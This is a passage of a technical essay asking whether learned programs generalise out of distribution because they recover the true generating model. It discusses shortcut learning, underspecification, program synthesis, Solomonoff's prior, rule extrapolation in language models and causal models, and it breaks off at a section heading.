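# Do learned programs generalise out of distribution because they recover the true model?

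## The claim and what it would take to test it

A machine-learning system learns a rule from training examples. The rule generalises out of distribution (OOD) if it still gives good answers on inputs from a different probability distribution than the training data. Developers usually check the rule on further examples from the same source, but in use the source tends to change and accuracy tends to fall. In slides on language models, Rogers (2026) asked why, if more computing power is the remedy, models "consistently perform worse out-of-distribution".

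One answer is that a rule still predicts well after the data distribution changes only if it matches the process that generated the data. That process is the true model, which may be a function, a program or a causal model. On this view, a learner that misses the true model has learned a shortcut, a rule that predicts well on the training distribution by using a regularity that doesn't hold after the change. Researchers who hold this view often add that systems that learn programs (explicit pieces of code) tend to find the true model, while neural networks tend to find shortcuts.

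### The argument for programs

The essay *No shortcuts to knowledge* gives the clearest informal statement of the claim. It sides with the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus in his exchange with the writer Scott Alexander over whether larger neural networks will be enough for human-level generality. Training adjusts a network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until the error on the training examples is small. The essay argues that nothing in this procedure favours a rule that also holds where there are no examples, so training settles on whatever lowers the error most easily.

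The essay attributes the resulting shortcuts to networks being "easy to vary". Many different settings of the weights fit the same examples, and they disagree elsewhere. A program is harder to vary: swap one operation for another and it will probably get some training example wrong, so a program that fits has less room to be wrong on other inputs. (This is much more plausible for short programs than for long ones, since anyone can add a line to a program that misfires only on an input absent from the examples.)

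The last step concerns causality, which the essay treats as "program editing". A probabilistic program makes random choices as it runs, so it can describe, line by line, how a set of data might come about. To work out what would happen if somebody changed one part of the world, you edit the matching line and run the program again. The essay claims that deep learning cannot represent causal models of this kind, "no matter how much we scale it", and that intelligence depends on them.

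In *Learning Compositional Rules via Neural Program Synthesis*, Nye, Solar-Lezama and colleagues (2020) apply the same idea to small artificial languages. One rule might turn the word "dax" into a red circle, and another might make "kiki" swap the phrases on either side of it. Someone who has worked out both rules from a few short phrases can interpret a phrase of any length. Nye and colleagues conclude that a correct program generalises "trivially" to new inputs, however far these lie from the examples, provided they follow the same rules.

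A blunter version appears in a Reddit discussion that Ash3nBlue opened on *Self-Programming Artificial Intelligence Using Code-Generating Language Models*. A commenter, yldedly, points to networks that can solve LEGO, a synthetic reasoning task, with six variables but not with more than about eight. yldedly argues that a network which had learned the algorithm would handle problems of any length, so these "must have learned a shortcut". This inference assumes that a network learns either the exact algorithm or a shortcut, with nothing in between. When another commenter replies that pretraining on large datasets pushes networks towards the underlying function, yldedly partly concedes the point, writing that shortcut learning "becomes less of a problem with scale, but not quickly enough". This treats shortcut learning as a matter of degree, which is a more defensible position.

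In the same thread, yldedly offers a deeper reason for the contrast, which is that a finite list of numbers cannot represent an instruction that applies to all cases. This is too strong, because a network with a single linear unit and a weight of 2 doubles every number. A better objection is that training seldom finds weights that apply to all cases unless a designer has built that property in, a claim that experiments can test.

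### Three kinds of distribution shift

A distribution shift is any difference between the distribution a learner trained on and the one it is used on. Shifts can require very different things of a learner. For example, a baker who has spent years making loaves of between 500 grams and one kilogram may have learned how long to bake a loaf of a given weight.

- Before a holiday, customers order mostly one-kilogram loaves. Every weight is familiar and only the frequencies have changed.
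- A customer orders a three-kilogram loaf. This input lies outside the support of the baker's experience, the support of a distribution being the set of inputs that have non-zero probability under it.
- The baker buys an oven that runs hotter. The loaves are the same as before, but the mechanism that links weight to baking time has changed.

A distribution over inputs x and correct answers y factors into P(x), how often each input turns up, and P(y | x), how answers depend on inputs. The holiday orders and the giant loaf change P(x), while the new oven changes P(y | x).

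Frequency shifts are the mildest, and a short calculation gives the reason. Write P for the training distribution, Q for the new one, and ℓ(x) for the size of the rule's error at input x. If no input is more than c times as likely under Q as under P, then

E_Q[ℓ(x)] ≤ c · E_P[ℓ(x)],

where E stands for the average under each distribution. Suppose the baker's times are off by one minute on average, and no weight has become more than five times as common. Then the average error over the holiday is at most five minutes, whatever rule the baker follows and however little it resembles the physics of bread. So a learner can get through a moderate frequency shift on training accuracy alone.

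The bound places no limit on the error for the three-kilogram loaf, because an input that had zero probability before is now infinitely more likely. Rules that agree up to one kilogram can differ by any amount above it. The learner's choice among them depends on its inductive bias, which is whatever makes it prefer one rule over another when both fit the data equally well. The hotter oven is a harder case, because even a perfect rule for the old oven gives wrong times in it.

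Whether a test is out of distribution (OOD) also depends on which data count as the training data. The networks in the LEGO dispute had trained first on a large body of text and then on the task. In Ash3nBlue's thread, yldedly objected that the longer problems were unfamiliar only relative to the task data, since the earlier text almost certainly included similar code. The other commenter doubted this because the task was synthetic and new, and the network's pretraining set was fairly small. Neither had looked through the text. The same question comes up in nearly every test of networks trained on much of the internet, so "OOD" means little unless the experimenter specifies which data it is relative to.

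### Program synthesis

Program synthesis is the automatic search for a program that meets a description of what it should do, often just a list of inputs with their correct outputs. *An introduction to program synthesis* uses the example of a system that is given "Joshua Nkomo" paired with "J. Nkomo" and must find code that shortens other names the same way.

The synthesiser searches through programs written in a domain-specific language (DSL), a small programming language whose built-in operations suit one kind of task. For names, four operations might be enough: take the first letter, take the last word, insert a fixed piece of text, and join two pieces. The synthesiser can try single operations, then combinations of two, then longer ones, until it reaches "first letter, then a full stop and a space, then last word". It will also find the program that prints "J. Nkomo" whatever the input.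 Both programs fit the one example, so a second name is needed to distinguish them.

Trying every program in order of length soon becomes too slow. *Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* (Chaudhuri, 2025) surveys the alternatives. Some methods start from an empty template and fill its gaps according to the DSL's grammar, discarding partial programs that provably cannot work. Others combine small programs into larger ones. A third group trains a neural network to propose likely programs, as Nye and colleagues do. Their system runs each proposed program G on every example and accepts it only if G(xᵢ) = yᵢ for all of them. If time runs out first, the system returns the candidate that got the most examples right.

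When fitting a neural network, by contrast, the designer fixes the form of the computation in advance, and training repeatedly adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the average error. The result is usually close on most of the examples, but no step passes or fails a candidate as a whole. The textbook *Deep Learning with Python* describes a large language model as "a big parametric curve", good for interpolating between things it has stored. A program can contain a loop, which can process a list of three thousand items in the same way as a list of three. Chaudhuri says that representations of this sort generalise "by construction". The two approaches overlap, since many systems mix code with neural components, and *Deep learning as program synthesis* proposes that training a network is itself a search for programs.

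However, a rule is not true just because it is written as a program. One of Chaudhuri's examples is a learned program that classifies the behaviour of laboratory mice from tracking data. It labels two mice as sniffing if they are close together or, when they are farther apart, if their accelerations are similar. Its accuracy is 0.87, against 0.89 for a neural network. Those two conditions are clearly not the process that makes a mouse sniff. The program is a readable summary of correlations, and it is as liable to be a shortcut as anything a neural network learns.

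A synthesiser that relies on a neural network also has its own training distribution, which consists of problems rather than inputs. Li and Ellis, in *Is Programming by Example Solved by LLMs*, found that further training made large language models much better at inferring programs from examples, provided the test problems were in-distribution. A program may therefore work on inputs of any size while the system that wrote it fails on an unfamiliar kind of problem. When experiments on program learners report "OOD generalisation", the term can refer to a program handling new inputs or a synthesiser handling new kinds of problem.

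### Recovery in function and recovery in structure

The claim that a learner has recovered the true model can mean two things. Recovery in function means the learned rule gives the same output as the true model on every input, even if it works differently inside. Recovery in structure means the learned rule also has the true model's parts and causal links, so it stays correct when someone changes one part.

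Two sorting programs show the difference. Selection sort repeatedly finds the smallest remaining item and swaps it into the next place from the front. Bubble sort repeatedly walks along the list, swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order. Both give the same output for every list, so a learner that finds bubble sort from data generated by selection sort has recovered the true model in function.

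Now suppose the sorter is limited to a single pass and given the list 3, 2, 4, 1. Selection sort swaps the 1 to the front and stops at 1, 2, 4, 3, while bubble sort moves the 4 to the end and stops at 2, 3, 1, 4. The limit is an intervention, meaning an outside change to one part of the process that leaves the other parts as they were. Both algorithms produce the same finished lists, so no number of finished lists could have revealed this difference.

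Nye and colleagues claim only functional recovery. They describe recovering the generating grammar "or some equivalent grammar", and an equivalent grammar is enough to handle new phrases in the same language. *No shortcuts to knowledge* needs a stronger kind of recovery. Its account of causes works only if one can edit a single line of the program and get the right answer, so the lines must correspond to parts of the world.

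Adapting to the baker's new oven also requires structure. A baker who knows only a table of weights and times must start again. One who understands that baking time depends separately on how fast dough heats and how hot the oven runs can keep the part about dough and replace the part about the oven. The structure doesn't include the new oven's temperature, so the baker still has to find that out.

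### Three claims in one

The argument for programs combines three claims:

Sufficiency: a learner that has recovered the true model will generalise robustly.

Necessity: a learner that generalises robustly must have recovered the true model.

Explanation: learned programs do better than neural networks on unfamiliar inputs because they recover the true model more often.

Suppose recovery means computing the same function as the true model, and robust generalisation means zero error under every possible distribution of inputs while the mechanism stays unchanged. Recovery is then necessary and sufficient for robust generalisation by definition, so an experiment could not test either claim. A rule that matches the true model on every input makes no errors. Conversely, for each input there is a distribution that puts all its probability on that input, so a rule with zero error under every distribution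 must match the true model everywhere. The claims become substantive when robustness means something real learners might achieve, such as a tolerable error over a stated range of shifts, or when the mechanism may change.

Read that way, each claim can be true while the other two are false. If bakers who understand the physics of dough can handle every order and every oven, sufficiency holds. But necessity fails if a colleague with no model of baking times does just as well by tapping each loaf and taking it out when it sounds hollow. Learned baking programs might also beat networks only because their DSL rules out absurd times, which would make the explanation false too. A defender can reply that the colleague does know a causal fact, that a finished loaf sounds hollow. This reply has some force, and it shifts the dispute about necessity to how much of the true model a learner must have.

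Recovering the true model could be necessary for generalising out of distribution without being sufficient, and without explaining why programs do better than networks. A learner that recovers the model could still fail because it lacks a value that has changed, just as a baker who understands the physics of baking could fail without knowing a new oven's temperature. Learned programs and networks might then both fail to generalise fully, with programs failing by less because of limits in the domain-specific language they are written in. The explanation could also hold when recovery is neither necessary nor sufficient. Programs might do better in the published comparisons because they found the generating rule, even though elsewhere recovered rules fail after the mechanism changes and cruder methods succeed without recovering the rule.

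The claims therefore need different tests. To test sufficiency, experimenters need a learner that they can verify has recovered the true model, and a shift under which it might still fail. Verification is easiest when they wrote the generating process themselves, as Nye and colleagues did. Even then, testing finitely many inputs cannot show that the learned program matches the true one on infinitely many, and no general procedure can decide whether two arbitrary programs always agree, so someone has to prove the match separately for each learned program. Verification is harder with natural data, because usually nobody knows the true model.

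A single learner that handles a stated range of shifts and demonstrably lacks the true model would refute the claim that generalising out of distribution requires recovering that model. The main difficulty with a neural network is showing that it lacks the true model, since failing to find the model among millions of weights is weak evidence that it is absent.

Chaudhuri offers a serious alternative explanation. A DSL is a form of regularisation. It steers a learner towards some rules and away from others, and its designer can write knowledge of the task into it. Restricted rules may hold up better under shift, even without recovering the true model, merely because they have less capacity to memorise accidents of the training data. Chaudhuri gives a reason of this kind for PROPEL, a system whose control rules add a neural network to a short program. These rules tend to memorise fewer low-level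 details of the training environment than purely neural ones.

One way to separate the two accounts is to compare programs that match the generating process with programs from the same DSL that do not. If the mismatched programs also outperform the networks, recovering the true model cannot be the whole reason programs generalise better. Experimenters also have to ask how the true model came to be in the search space. Nye and colleagues drew their artificial languages from the same family of grammars that their system searches, so the search space contained a correct answer before any learning began. A network that maps phrases directly to outputs did not have this advantage.

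## Why data do not select the true program, and what a preference for short programs adds

Even if a learner's search space contains the true program, the examples cannot distinguish it from the other programs that fit them. Suppose the examples pair each whole number from 1 to 8 with its double. The program "double n" fits all eight pairs, and so does "double n, but return 0 above 8". Replacing the 0 with other numbers gives infinitely many more programs that fit, and no two of them agree on every input above 8.

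The same trick works on any finite data set. If a function f gives the right output at the inputs x₁, x₂, …, x_k, then so does

g(x) = f(x) + h(x) · (x − x₁)(x − x₂) … (x − x_k)

for any function h, because the product is zero at every example. Everywhere else, a suitable h gives g any value at all. In the doubling case the product equals 40,320 at n = 9, so setting h(9) to −18/40,320 changes the answer there from 18 to 0.

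*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) traces the problem back to the ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus, who pointed out that anyone who has reviewed only some cases may have left out the one that breaks the rule. The treatise accepts this but denies that it defeats induction. Nobody should be certain of a universal rule, yet some rules deserve more belief than others. When Fred walks past houses numbered 1, 2 and 3, he expects 4 next, although a street numbered by the primes would continue with 5. (Strictly, 1 is not a prime, which makes the rival rule odder still.)

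More examples constrain a program only at the inputs they cover. A million more pairs with n between 1 and 8 would not rule out any of the rival programs, but one pair at n = 9 would rule out all of them except the one that returns 18 whenever n is above 8.

### Shortcuts and underspecification in trained networks

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates the problem with a small three-layer network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network easily classified new pictures with this layout, but its accuracy fell to the level of random guessing when position no longer matched the category. So it had learned to use the objects' position and ignore their shape.

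At least three rules solve the training task: classify by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. No test on similar pictures can distinguish them. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole picture, could not have learned the position rule. It could still count white pixels, so its design does not guarantee that it learns the shape rule.

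Geirhos and colleagues also collected larger cases. Image classifiers trained on cows that mostly stood on grass failed to recognise cows at the beach. A pneumonia detector learned to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, partly from a metal token visible on the scan, and used that hospital's pneumonia rate in its predictions. Its performance dropped on scans from new hospitals. Geirhos and colleagues argued that larger data sets would not remove opportunities to learn such shortcuts, because "data alone rarely constrains a model sufficiently".

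The stars and moons example does not show whether the network would learn the same shortcut every time. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) examined how much the outcome depends on chance. It calls a training procedure underspecified when the procedure can return many different predictors that score equally well on held-out data from the training domain.

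*How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021) describes an experiment with fifty copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. The researchers trained all fifty on the same pictures with the same code. Only the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the order of the data, differed. The copies had practically equal accuracy on ImageNet, a large benchmark of labelled photographs. The researchers then tested them on ImageNet-C, which contains the same photographs with blur, pixelation and other damage. On some kinds of damage, accuracy varied between copies by orders of magnitude more than it had on the clean photographs. A copy that did well on one kind could do badly on another.

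A much larger model, first trained on 300 million images, showed a similar pattern when the team changed the seed only in the last stage of training. The seed also affected how well networks detected diabetic eye disease in images from a type of camera not used in their training. The fifty copies had learned many different rules, which the standard test could not rank. This is hard to reconcile with the view that a network finds either the true rule or one particular shortcut.

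The 2020 paper also has an example in which the learner already knows the form of the true model. In the textbook model of an epidemic, infected people pass on the disease at rate β and recover at rate γ. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, the number of infected people grows in proportion to e^((β − γ)t), where t is time. A learner can therefore estimate β − γ from early counts, but not β and γ separately. The infected share of the population peaks at about 15 per cent if β = 0.2 and γ = 0.1 per day, but at about 3 per cent if β = 0.4 and γ = 0.3, even though the early curve is the same. So a learner that has the right program except for these two numbers can still be unable to forecast the epidemic from early data.

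### Learning by elimination

So far the data have been finite, but a learner that keeps receiving examples might eventually find the true program. E. Mark Gold (1967), in *Language identification in the limit*, asked when such a learner settles on a correct answer and stays with it. The simplest strategy in the field that grew out of his work is identification by enumeration. The textbook chapter *Beyond Identification by Enumeration* defines it as always conjecturing the first hypothesis on a fixed list that is consistent with the data so far.

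To prove that this works, suppose the first correct program is number 500 on the list. Each of the 499 programs before it gives a wrong answer on at least one input. When that input appears, the learner permanently rejects the program. If every input eventually appears, the learner rejects all 499 in finite time. It then moves to number 500 and stays there, because no example can contradict a correct program.

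The guarantee requires that the list contain a correct program. Every program on the list must also return an answer for every input, since otherwise the learner could wait forever for one to finish. Even when these conditions hold, the learner never knows that it has found a correct program, because the next example might refute its current conjecture.

Distribution shift breaks the condition that every input eventually appears. If all the training inputs lie between 1 and 8, and the list puts "double n, but return 0 above 8" ahead of "double n", the learner adopts the first program and keeps it, however long it trains. If the order were reversed, it would choose the correct program from the start. The order of the list is the learner's inductive bias, and it alone determines the choice between programs that differ only outside the support of the training data. The synthesiser that tries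 every program from the shortest upwards is an enumerator of this kind, with its list ordered by length.

Even where the guarantee holds, it ensures only that the learned program computes the same function as the true one, possibly by a different algorithm. For example, selection sort and bubble sort give the same output for any list of numbers, so the learner would keep whichever came first on its list of candidate programs.

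Gold's setting for languages is harder still, because the learner sees only sentences that belong to the language, so if it guesses too large a language it never meets a counterexample. Gold proved that no learner can succeed on every member of a class that contains all finite languages and at least one infinite language. Suppose a teacher repeats one sentence of the infinite language until the learner guesses the language consisting of that sentence alone, which it must eventually do if it can learn every finite language. The teacher then adds a second sentence and repeats both until the learner guesses the language of those two, and so on. Every sentence of the infinite language eventually appears, but the learner changes its guess infinitely often and so never settles on that language.

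Many cognitive scientists have read this theorem as a precise form of the argument that children must be born with a disposition towards certain languages, though Johnson (2004) notes that views differ about exactly what it shows. For program learning, the theorem implies that the learner must have starting preferences, whatever their origin, because the sentences alone cannot keep it from choosing a language that is too large.

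### Weighting programs by length

The starting preference usually proposed is for simplicity. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* presents it as a compromise between two old principles. Epicurus advised keeping every theory that is consistent with the data. Taken literally, this makes a watch useless, because a reading of one o'clock is consistent with it being one o'clock, but also with it being three o'clock and the watch being two hours slow. Occam's razor is to prefer the simplest theory. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff combined the two by keeping every program but giving shorter ones more weight.

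Solomonoff's prior gives a program of length L bits the weight 2^(−L), so each extra bit halves the weight. As data arrive, the learner removes the programs they contradict and predicts with a weighted average of the rest. If the programs predict probabilities, the learner instead multiplies each program's weight by the probability that program gave to the data.

Suppose that "double n" takes 10 bits and "double n, but return 0 above 8" takes 18. Both fit n = 1 to 8 perfectly, so the data leave the ratio of their weights alone, and that ratio is

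2^(−10) / 2^(−18) = 2^8 = 256.

The prior favours plain doubling by 256 to 1 over one rival, but there are many others. If a hundred different 18-bit programs fit the examples and give the wrong output at n = 9, their combined weight is 100 against 256, and plain doubling gets only 72 per cent of the total.

A close relative, minimum description length (MDL), picks a single program instead of averaging. It chooses the program H with the smallest value of

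L(H) + L(D | H),

where L(H) is the length of the program in bits and L(D | H) is the number of bits needed to correct its predictions so that they reproduce the data D exactly. The second term lets the method tolerate noise. Suppose somebody miscopies the pair for n = 3 as 7 instead of 6. Listing all eight outputs at five bits each takes 40 bits. "Double n" takes 10, plus three bits to say which output is wrong and five to give its value, for a total of 18. A polynomial of degree seven can pass through all eight points, slip included, but it needs eight coefficients, and at n = 9 it gives −10. The cheaper description gives 18.

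*No shortcuts to knowledge* claims that a program which fits has little room to be wrong. A sound statistical argument makes this precise for short programs, because there are few of them. At most 524,286 programs have 18 bits or fewer. A program that errs on more than a tenth of inputs from the training distribution gets 200 independent examples right with probability below 0.9^200, or about 7 in 10 billion. The chance that any of these short programs is that bad and still fits all 200 examples is therefore under 1 in 2,500. There are vastly more long programs, so a long program's success on the same examples is much weaker evidence.

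However, the tenth in this calculation refers to the training distribution. "Double n, but return 0 above 8" makes no errors on that distribution, which has no inputs above 8, so it passes any number of examples. Counting short programs explains why those that fit the examples generalise to new inputs from the same source. To cover inputs above 8, the argument must also assume that the true rule is short.

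### What Solomonoff's bound guarantees

The strongest theorem in favour of Solomonoff's prior limits the total error of its predictions. Let μ be the true process, which generates a sequence of bits and may do so partly at random, and let K(μ) be the length of the shortest program for μ. At each step t, write μ_t for the true probability that the next bit is 1, given the bits so far, and ξ_t for the probability that the weighted average assigns. Then

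Σ_t E_μ[(ξ_t − μ_t)²] ≤ (ln 2 / 2) · K(μ),

where the sum runs over the whole infinite sequence. (Some versions of the prior add a constant on the right.) Solomonoff published the result fourteen years after his first paper on the prior, according to *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, which calls it the key justification for using the method on long sequences of low complexity.

The proof has three steps, which *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) gives in a more general form. First, the average includes μ with weight 2^(−K(μ)) and has no negative terms, so the probability it gives to any sequence is at least 2^(−K(μ)) times the probability μ gives. Second, taking logarithms shows that ln(μ/ξ) is at most K(μ) · ln 2, where μ and ξ now stand for the probabilities of the whole sequence. Third, the expected value of that logarithm is a sum with one term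 per time step, and each term is at least twice the squared difference between the two predictions. Dividing by two gives the bound.

For a true process of 10 bits, the limit is about 3.5. The prediction can then be off by half (a squared error of 0.25) at no more than 13 steps in expectation, out of infinitely many. For a process of a million bits, the limit is about 347,000, so it guarantees little on a short data set. The ideal predictor is also uncomputable, so real systems can only approximate it.

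The subscript in E_μ means that the average is over sequences from the true process, and the learner's predictions are accurate on those. The bound does not limit the error under distribution shift, where the training sequence comes from μ and the test sequence comes from something else.

The bound still applies under a shift if we treat the training data, the change and the test data as one long sequence, and let μ be the process that generates all of it. K(μ) is then larger, because μ must also describe the change. But the errors that the bound permits can fall on the inputs after the shift. Suppose the 18-bit program is the true one, so that the answers drop to 0 above 8. If the learner considers only the two programs, it gives the right answer at n = 9 a probability of 1 in 257. Once it sees the 0, it discards plain doubling and makes no further mistakes, which keeps it well within the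 bound. But if nobody shows it the right answers, it makes the same mistake at 10, at 11 and from then on. The theorem assumes that the learner sees each outcome before it predicts the next, and a system in use often gets no such feedback.

The bound also covers only predictions and does not identify the true program. Hutter writes that in this setting "we are not interested in identifying the true environment". Programs that agree on everything observed keep their relative weights forever, so the true one may never outweigh its rivals. This weakens the claim that robust prediction requires recovery. The ideal learner predicts well by averaging over many programs, and the proof does not require it to settle on one. Its predictions converge to those of the true process on the observed sequence, so it recovers the process in function there, with no such guarantee elsewhere.

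### The choice of language

Program length depends on the programming language. A language could have a built-in operation called "clip-double", which doubles numbers up to 8 and returns 0 above that. The program with the cut-off would then be short, and plain doubling would be long, because it would have to use clip-double and then correct its outputs for inputs above 8. If the lengths swap, so that clip-double takes 10 bits and plain doubling 18, the odds become 256 to 1 in favour of the cut-off, even though the data are the same eight pairs.

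The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised this problem in the 1950s with colours. A thing is "grue" if it is green and somebody examines it before some future date, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but the two descriptions disagree about emeralds first examined after the date. Which description is more complicated depends on the words a speaker starts with. We need a date to define "grue", but a speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" (blue if examined before the date, otherwise green) needs one to define "green", which means grue if examined before the date and otherwise bleen. Clip-double is a grue-like operation with the number 8 in place of the date.

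The standard reply appeals to the invariance theorem. For any two general-purpose programming languages U and V there is a constant c such that, for every object x,

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c,

where K_U and K_V are the lengths of the shortest descriptions in each language. The constant is the length of an interpreter for V written in U, and it doesn't depend on x. So no general-purpose language is worse than another by more than a fixed amount.

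Within the training distribution, the choice of language has a limited effect. Changing it adds at most (ln 2 / 2) · c to the bound on total error, however long the sequence. But when two rules agree on all the data, changing the language can change which one is preferred. In the doubling example, this takes a swing of only 16 bits, from 8 in favour of a rule to 8 against it, and interpreters for real languages are thousands of bits long or more. More data from the training region does not shrink this effect, because both rules fit every example there equally well.

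A better reply is that clip-double is contrived. Ordinary programming languages have operations such as addition and repetition because people found them useful for many problems, and a language with a special cut-off at 8 would make most other programs longer. Hutter suggests a related way to choose a prior, which is to start with the universal prior and update it on all experience before the current problem. In an example from *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, Fred's friend Scott has already seen that the house after number 3 is number 5, so he takes the prime-number theory more seriously than Fred does. He may still think it more likely that number 4 is missing for some other reason.

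This seems right to me as a description of good practice, but it changes the argument for programs.

The case for short programs now rests on the empirical fact that the rules behind new problems tend to be short in languages that worked well on old ones. In program synthesis, the designer of the DSL assumes that this will hold for the DSL and the problems it is meant to solve. The assumption was almost certain to hold for Nye and colleagues, because they chose test languages that matched their DSL.

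One can also limit which shifts count as a fair test. *Model Successor Functions* (Chang and Bisk, 2025) studies problems with a natural measure of difficulty, such as the length of a list or the number of moves in a search. The learner trains on difficulties up to some level and has to continue beyond it. Each level must follow from the last by a definite operation, so that a test cannot depart from the training data in arbitrary ways. The rule for getting from one level to the next must also eventually become fixed. This excludes endless switching, but it doesn't exclude clip-double, which needs only one switch just after the last training level.

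### Prompts that never occur in training

Language models make it easy to measure the gap between training accuracy and behaviour outside the training distribution. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, trained a Transformer, the type of network behind most large language models, on strings such as ab, aabb and aaabbb. Every string obeys two rules: it has as many a's as b's, and no a follows a b. A prompt such as abaa breaks the second rule, so it has zero probability in training. The model can still satisfy the first rule by adding two b's.

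Nothing in the training objective rewards it for doing so. Training and testing both measure how far the model's distribution q is from the true distribution p, using the divergence

KL(p‖q) = Σ_x p(x) · ln(p(x) / q(x)).

A string with p(x) = 0 contributes nothing to the sum, so q can complete impossible prompts in any way without affecting the score. Even infinite data and a perfect test score leave those completions open. (In the same way, several causal graphs can share one distribution.)

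Reizinger and colleagues confirmed this by training three versions of the model. The ordinary version's completions followed the first rule on 43.7 per cent of impossible prompts of length eight, averaged over 20 runs, up from zero before training. The second version received extra training on helpful completions, and the third on misleading ones. All three reached the same minimal test loss, but their completions followed the rule at very different rates. The ordinary version's 43.7 per cent must therefore come from its inductive bias.

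Few prompts have zero probability in real text, but very rare prompts cause nearly the same problem. Reizinger and colleagues prove this for in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. In a simplified setting, they take a distribution that has this ability and construct another that lacks it on long prompts of a given form. Such prompts become less probable as they get longer, so the divergence between the two distributions can be made arbitrarily small.

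*Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* (Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues, 2024) extended the experiment to six artificial languages and five kinds of network. Each language combines two rules, and each test prompt breaks the second. The table gives the percentage of completions that satisfied the first rule, averaged over five runs. The LSTM is an older design that reads one symbol at a time and carries a memory forward, the xLSTM is a recent extension of it, and Mamba is a newer alternative to the Transformer. A purely linear model, omitted here, could not learn the languages.

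| Language | Chance | LSTM | xLSTM | Mamba | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with b, even number of a's | 50.0 | 86.2 | 67.9 | 59.1 | 44.5 |
| b's, then an even number of a's | 50.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 95.9 | 6.7 |
| a's, then equally many b's | 15.4 | 37.6 | 43.8 | 29.6 | 65.7 |
| Nested brackets of two kinds | 12.7 | 54.3 | 68.9 | 64.4 | 98.0 |
| Equal runs of a's, b's and c's | 0.3 | 6.8 | 11.6 | 9.9 | 18.7 |
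| Paired brackets, nesting optional | 12.7 | 100.0 | 76.7 | 68.4 | 98.0 |

The third row is the most informative because all four networks followed both rules perfectly on ordinary prompts but scored between 30 and 66 per cent on impossible ones. The Transformer did best on the impossible prompts despite a slightly higher test loss than the others (0.022 against 0.019). The same happened with runs of a's, b's and c's. The Transformer's failures in the first two rows are less informative, because it also did badly on ordinary prompts in those languages and so had not learned them.

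The exact percentages deserve some caution because results varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 16 points for the Transformer in the third row and 21 for the LSTM. Mészáros and colleagues also report the highest accuracy for each rule, which makes every network look better than it was. Still, no architecture did best on every language, so good extrapolation on one language did not reliably predict good extrapolation on another.

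It is less clear what these scores show about recovering the true model. A program that picks a number n and prints n a's followed by n b's generates the third language exactly, but it can never produce a string that starts with abaa, so it gives no continuation for that prompt. A program that defines the same language by checking the two rules separately does suggest a continuation, once somebody decides to ignore the broken rule. People find it sensible when a network completes abaa with two b's, but the process that generated the network's training data provides no correct answer to compare that completion with.

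Mészáros and colleagues acknowledge the need for a standard and build one from Solomonoff's prior. The original version has no impossible prompts, because it gives every sequence some probability, but it requires training and test data to form a single sequence. Their version separates the two. Each candidate program pᵢ must specify how it would complete every prompt, including those that it would never generate itself. The learner weights the candidates by their length and by their fit to the training data D, and then predicts with

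p(next symbol | prompt, D) = Σᵢ α(pᵢ | D) · pᵢ(next symbol | prompt),

where α(pᵢ | D) is the weight of program pᵢ after training. The prompt itself does not change the weights. Solomonoff's original predictor converges to the true probabilities whatever positive weights it starts with. This one does not, because candidates that fit D equally well can disagree about impossible prompts, and then the starting weights decide the answer even with unlimited data. Mészáros and colleagues set them to favour short programs.

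Mészáros and colleagues also looked for signs of such a preference in a real network. While the Transformer was learning the third language, it first gave high probability to all strings with the a's before the b's, and only later narrowed this to strings with equal numbers of each. They argue that the ordering rule is simpler and that their ideal learner would acquire the rules in the same order. The evidence comes from one small language, and learning the simpler rule first doesn't show that the network prefers the simplest continuation of an impossible prompt. They conjecture that models trained to approximate the ideal learner would extrapolate rules better, but leave testing this to future work.

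## The theorem that adapting to enough shifts requires a causal model

Data can fit several causal stories equally well, just as a list of examples can fit several programs. Take two variables, X and Y, that are each either 0 or 1, with

P(X = 1) = 0.5, P(Y = 1 | X = 1) = 0.8, P(Y = 1 | X = 0) = 0.2.

Suppose X and Y are binary variables and X causes Y. A fair coin toss determines X, and Y matches X 80 per cent of the time. Alternatively, suppose Y causes X, so that the coin toss determines Y, and X matches Y 80 per cent of the time. Both processes produce (0, 0) and (1, 1) with probability 0.4 each, and (0, 1) and (1, 0) with probability 0.1 each. A learner that only observes pairs therefore cannot tell which process produced them, however many it sees.

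The processes differ when somebody sets X to 1 by hand. If X causes Y, the probability that Y = 1 rises to 0.8. If Y causes X, forcing X doesn't affect Y, so the probability stays at 0.5. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the do-operator to express setting a variable by hand. P(Y = 1 | X = 1) is the proportion of cases with Y = 1 among those where X happens to be 1, which is 0.8 for both processes. P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) is the probability that Y = 1 after somebody forces X to be 1, which depends on which process is true.

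A causal Bayesian network is a model that can answer both kinds of question. It consists of a graph with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects, with no loops, and a table for each variable that gives its probabilities for every setting of its direct causes (its parents, written pa). The probability of a full set of values is the product of the table entries:

P(v₁, …, v_n) = P(v₁ | pa₁) · … · P(v_n | pa_n).

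To work out the effect of do(X = 1), we delete the factor for X and set X to 1 in the other factors. If X causes Y, the product is P(X) · P(Y | X), and deleting P(X) leaves P(Y | X = 1), which gives 0.8. If Y causes X, the product is P(Y) · P(X | Y), and deleting P(X | Y) leaves P(Y), which gives 0.5. This is the "program editing" of *No shortcuts to knowledge*, applied to a factor instead of a line of code.

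A learner without a causal model might still cope with distribution shift if its inductive bias happened to suit the problem. Pearl and Elias Bareinboim had worked out what causal knowledge allows a result from one population to be applied to another, but their theory covers learners whose assumptions are all about causal structure. Neural networks have many other biases. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that those biases cannot replace a causal model when a learner must adapt to a sufficiently wide range of shifts.

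### Shifts as interventions

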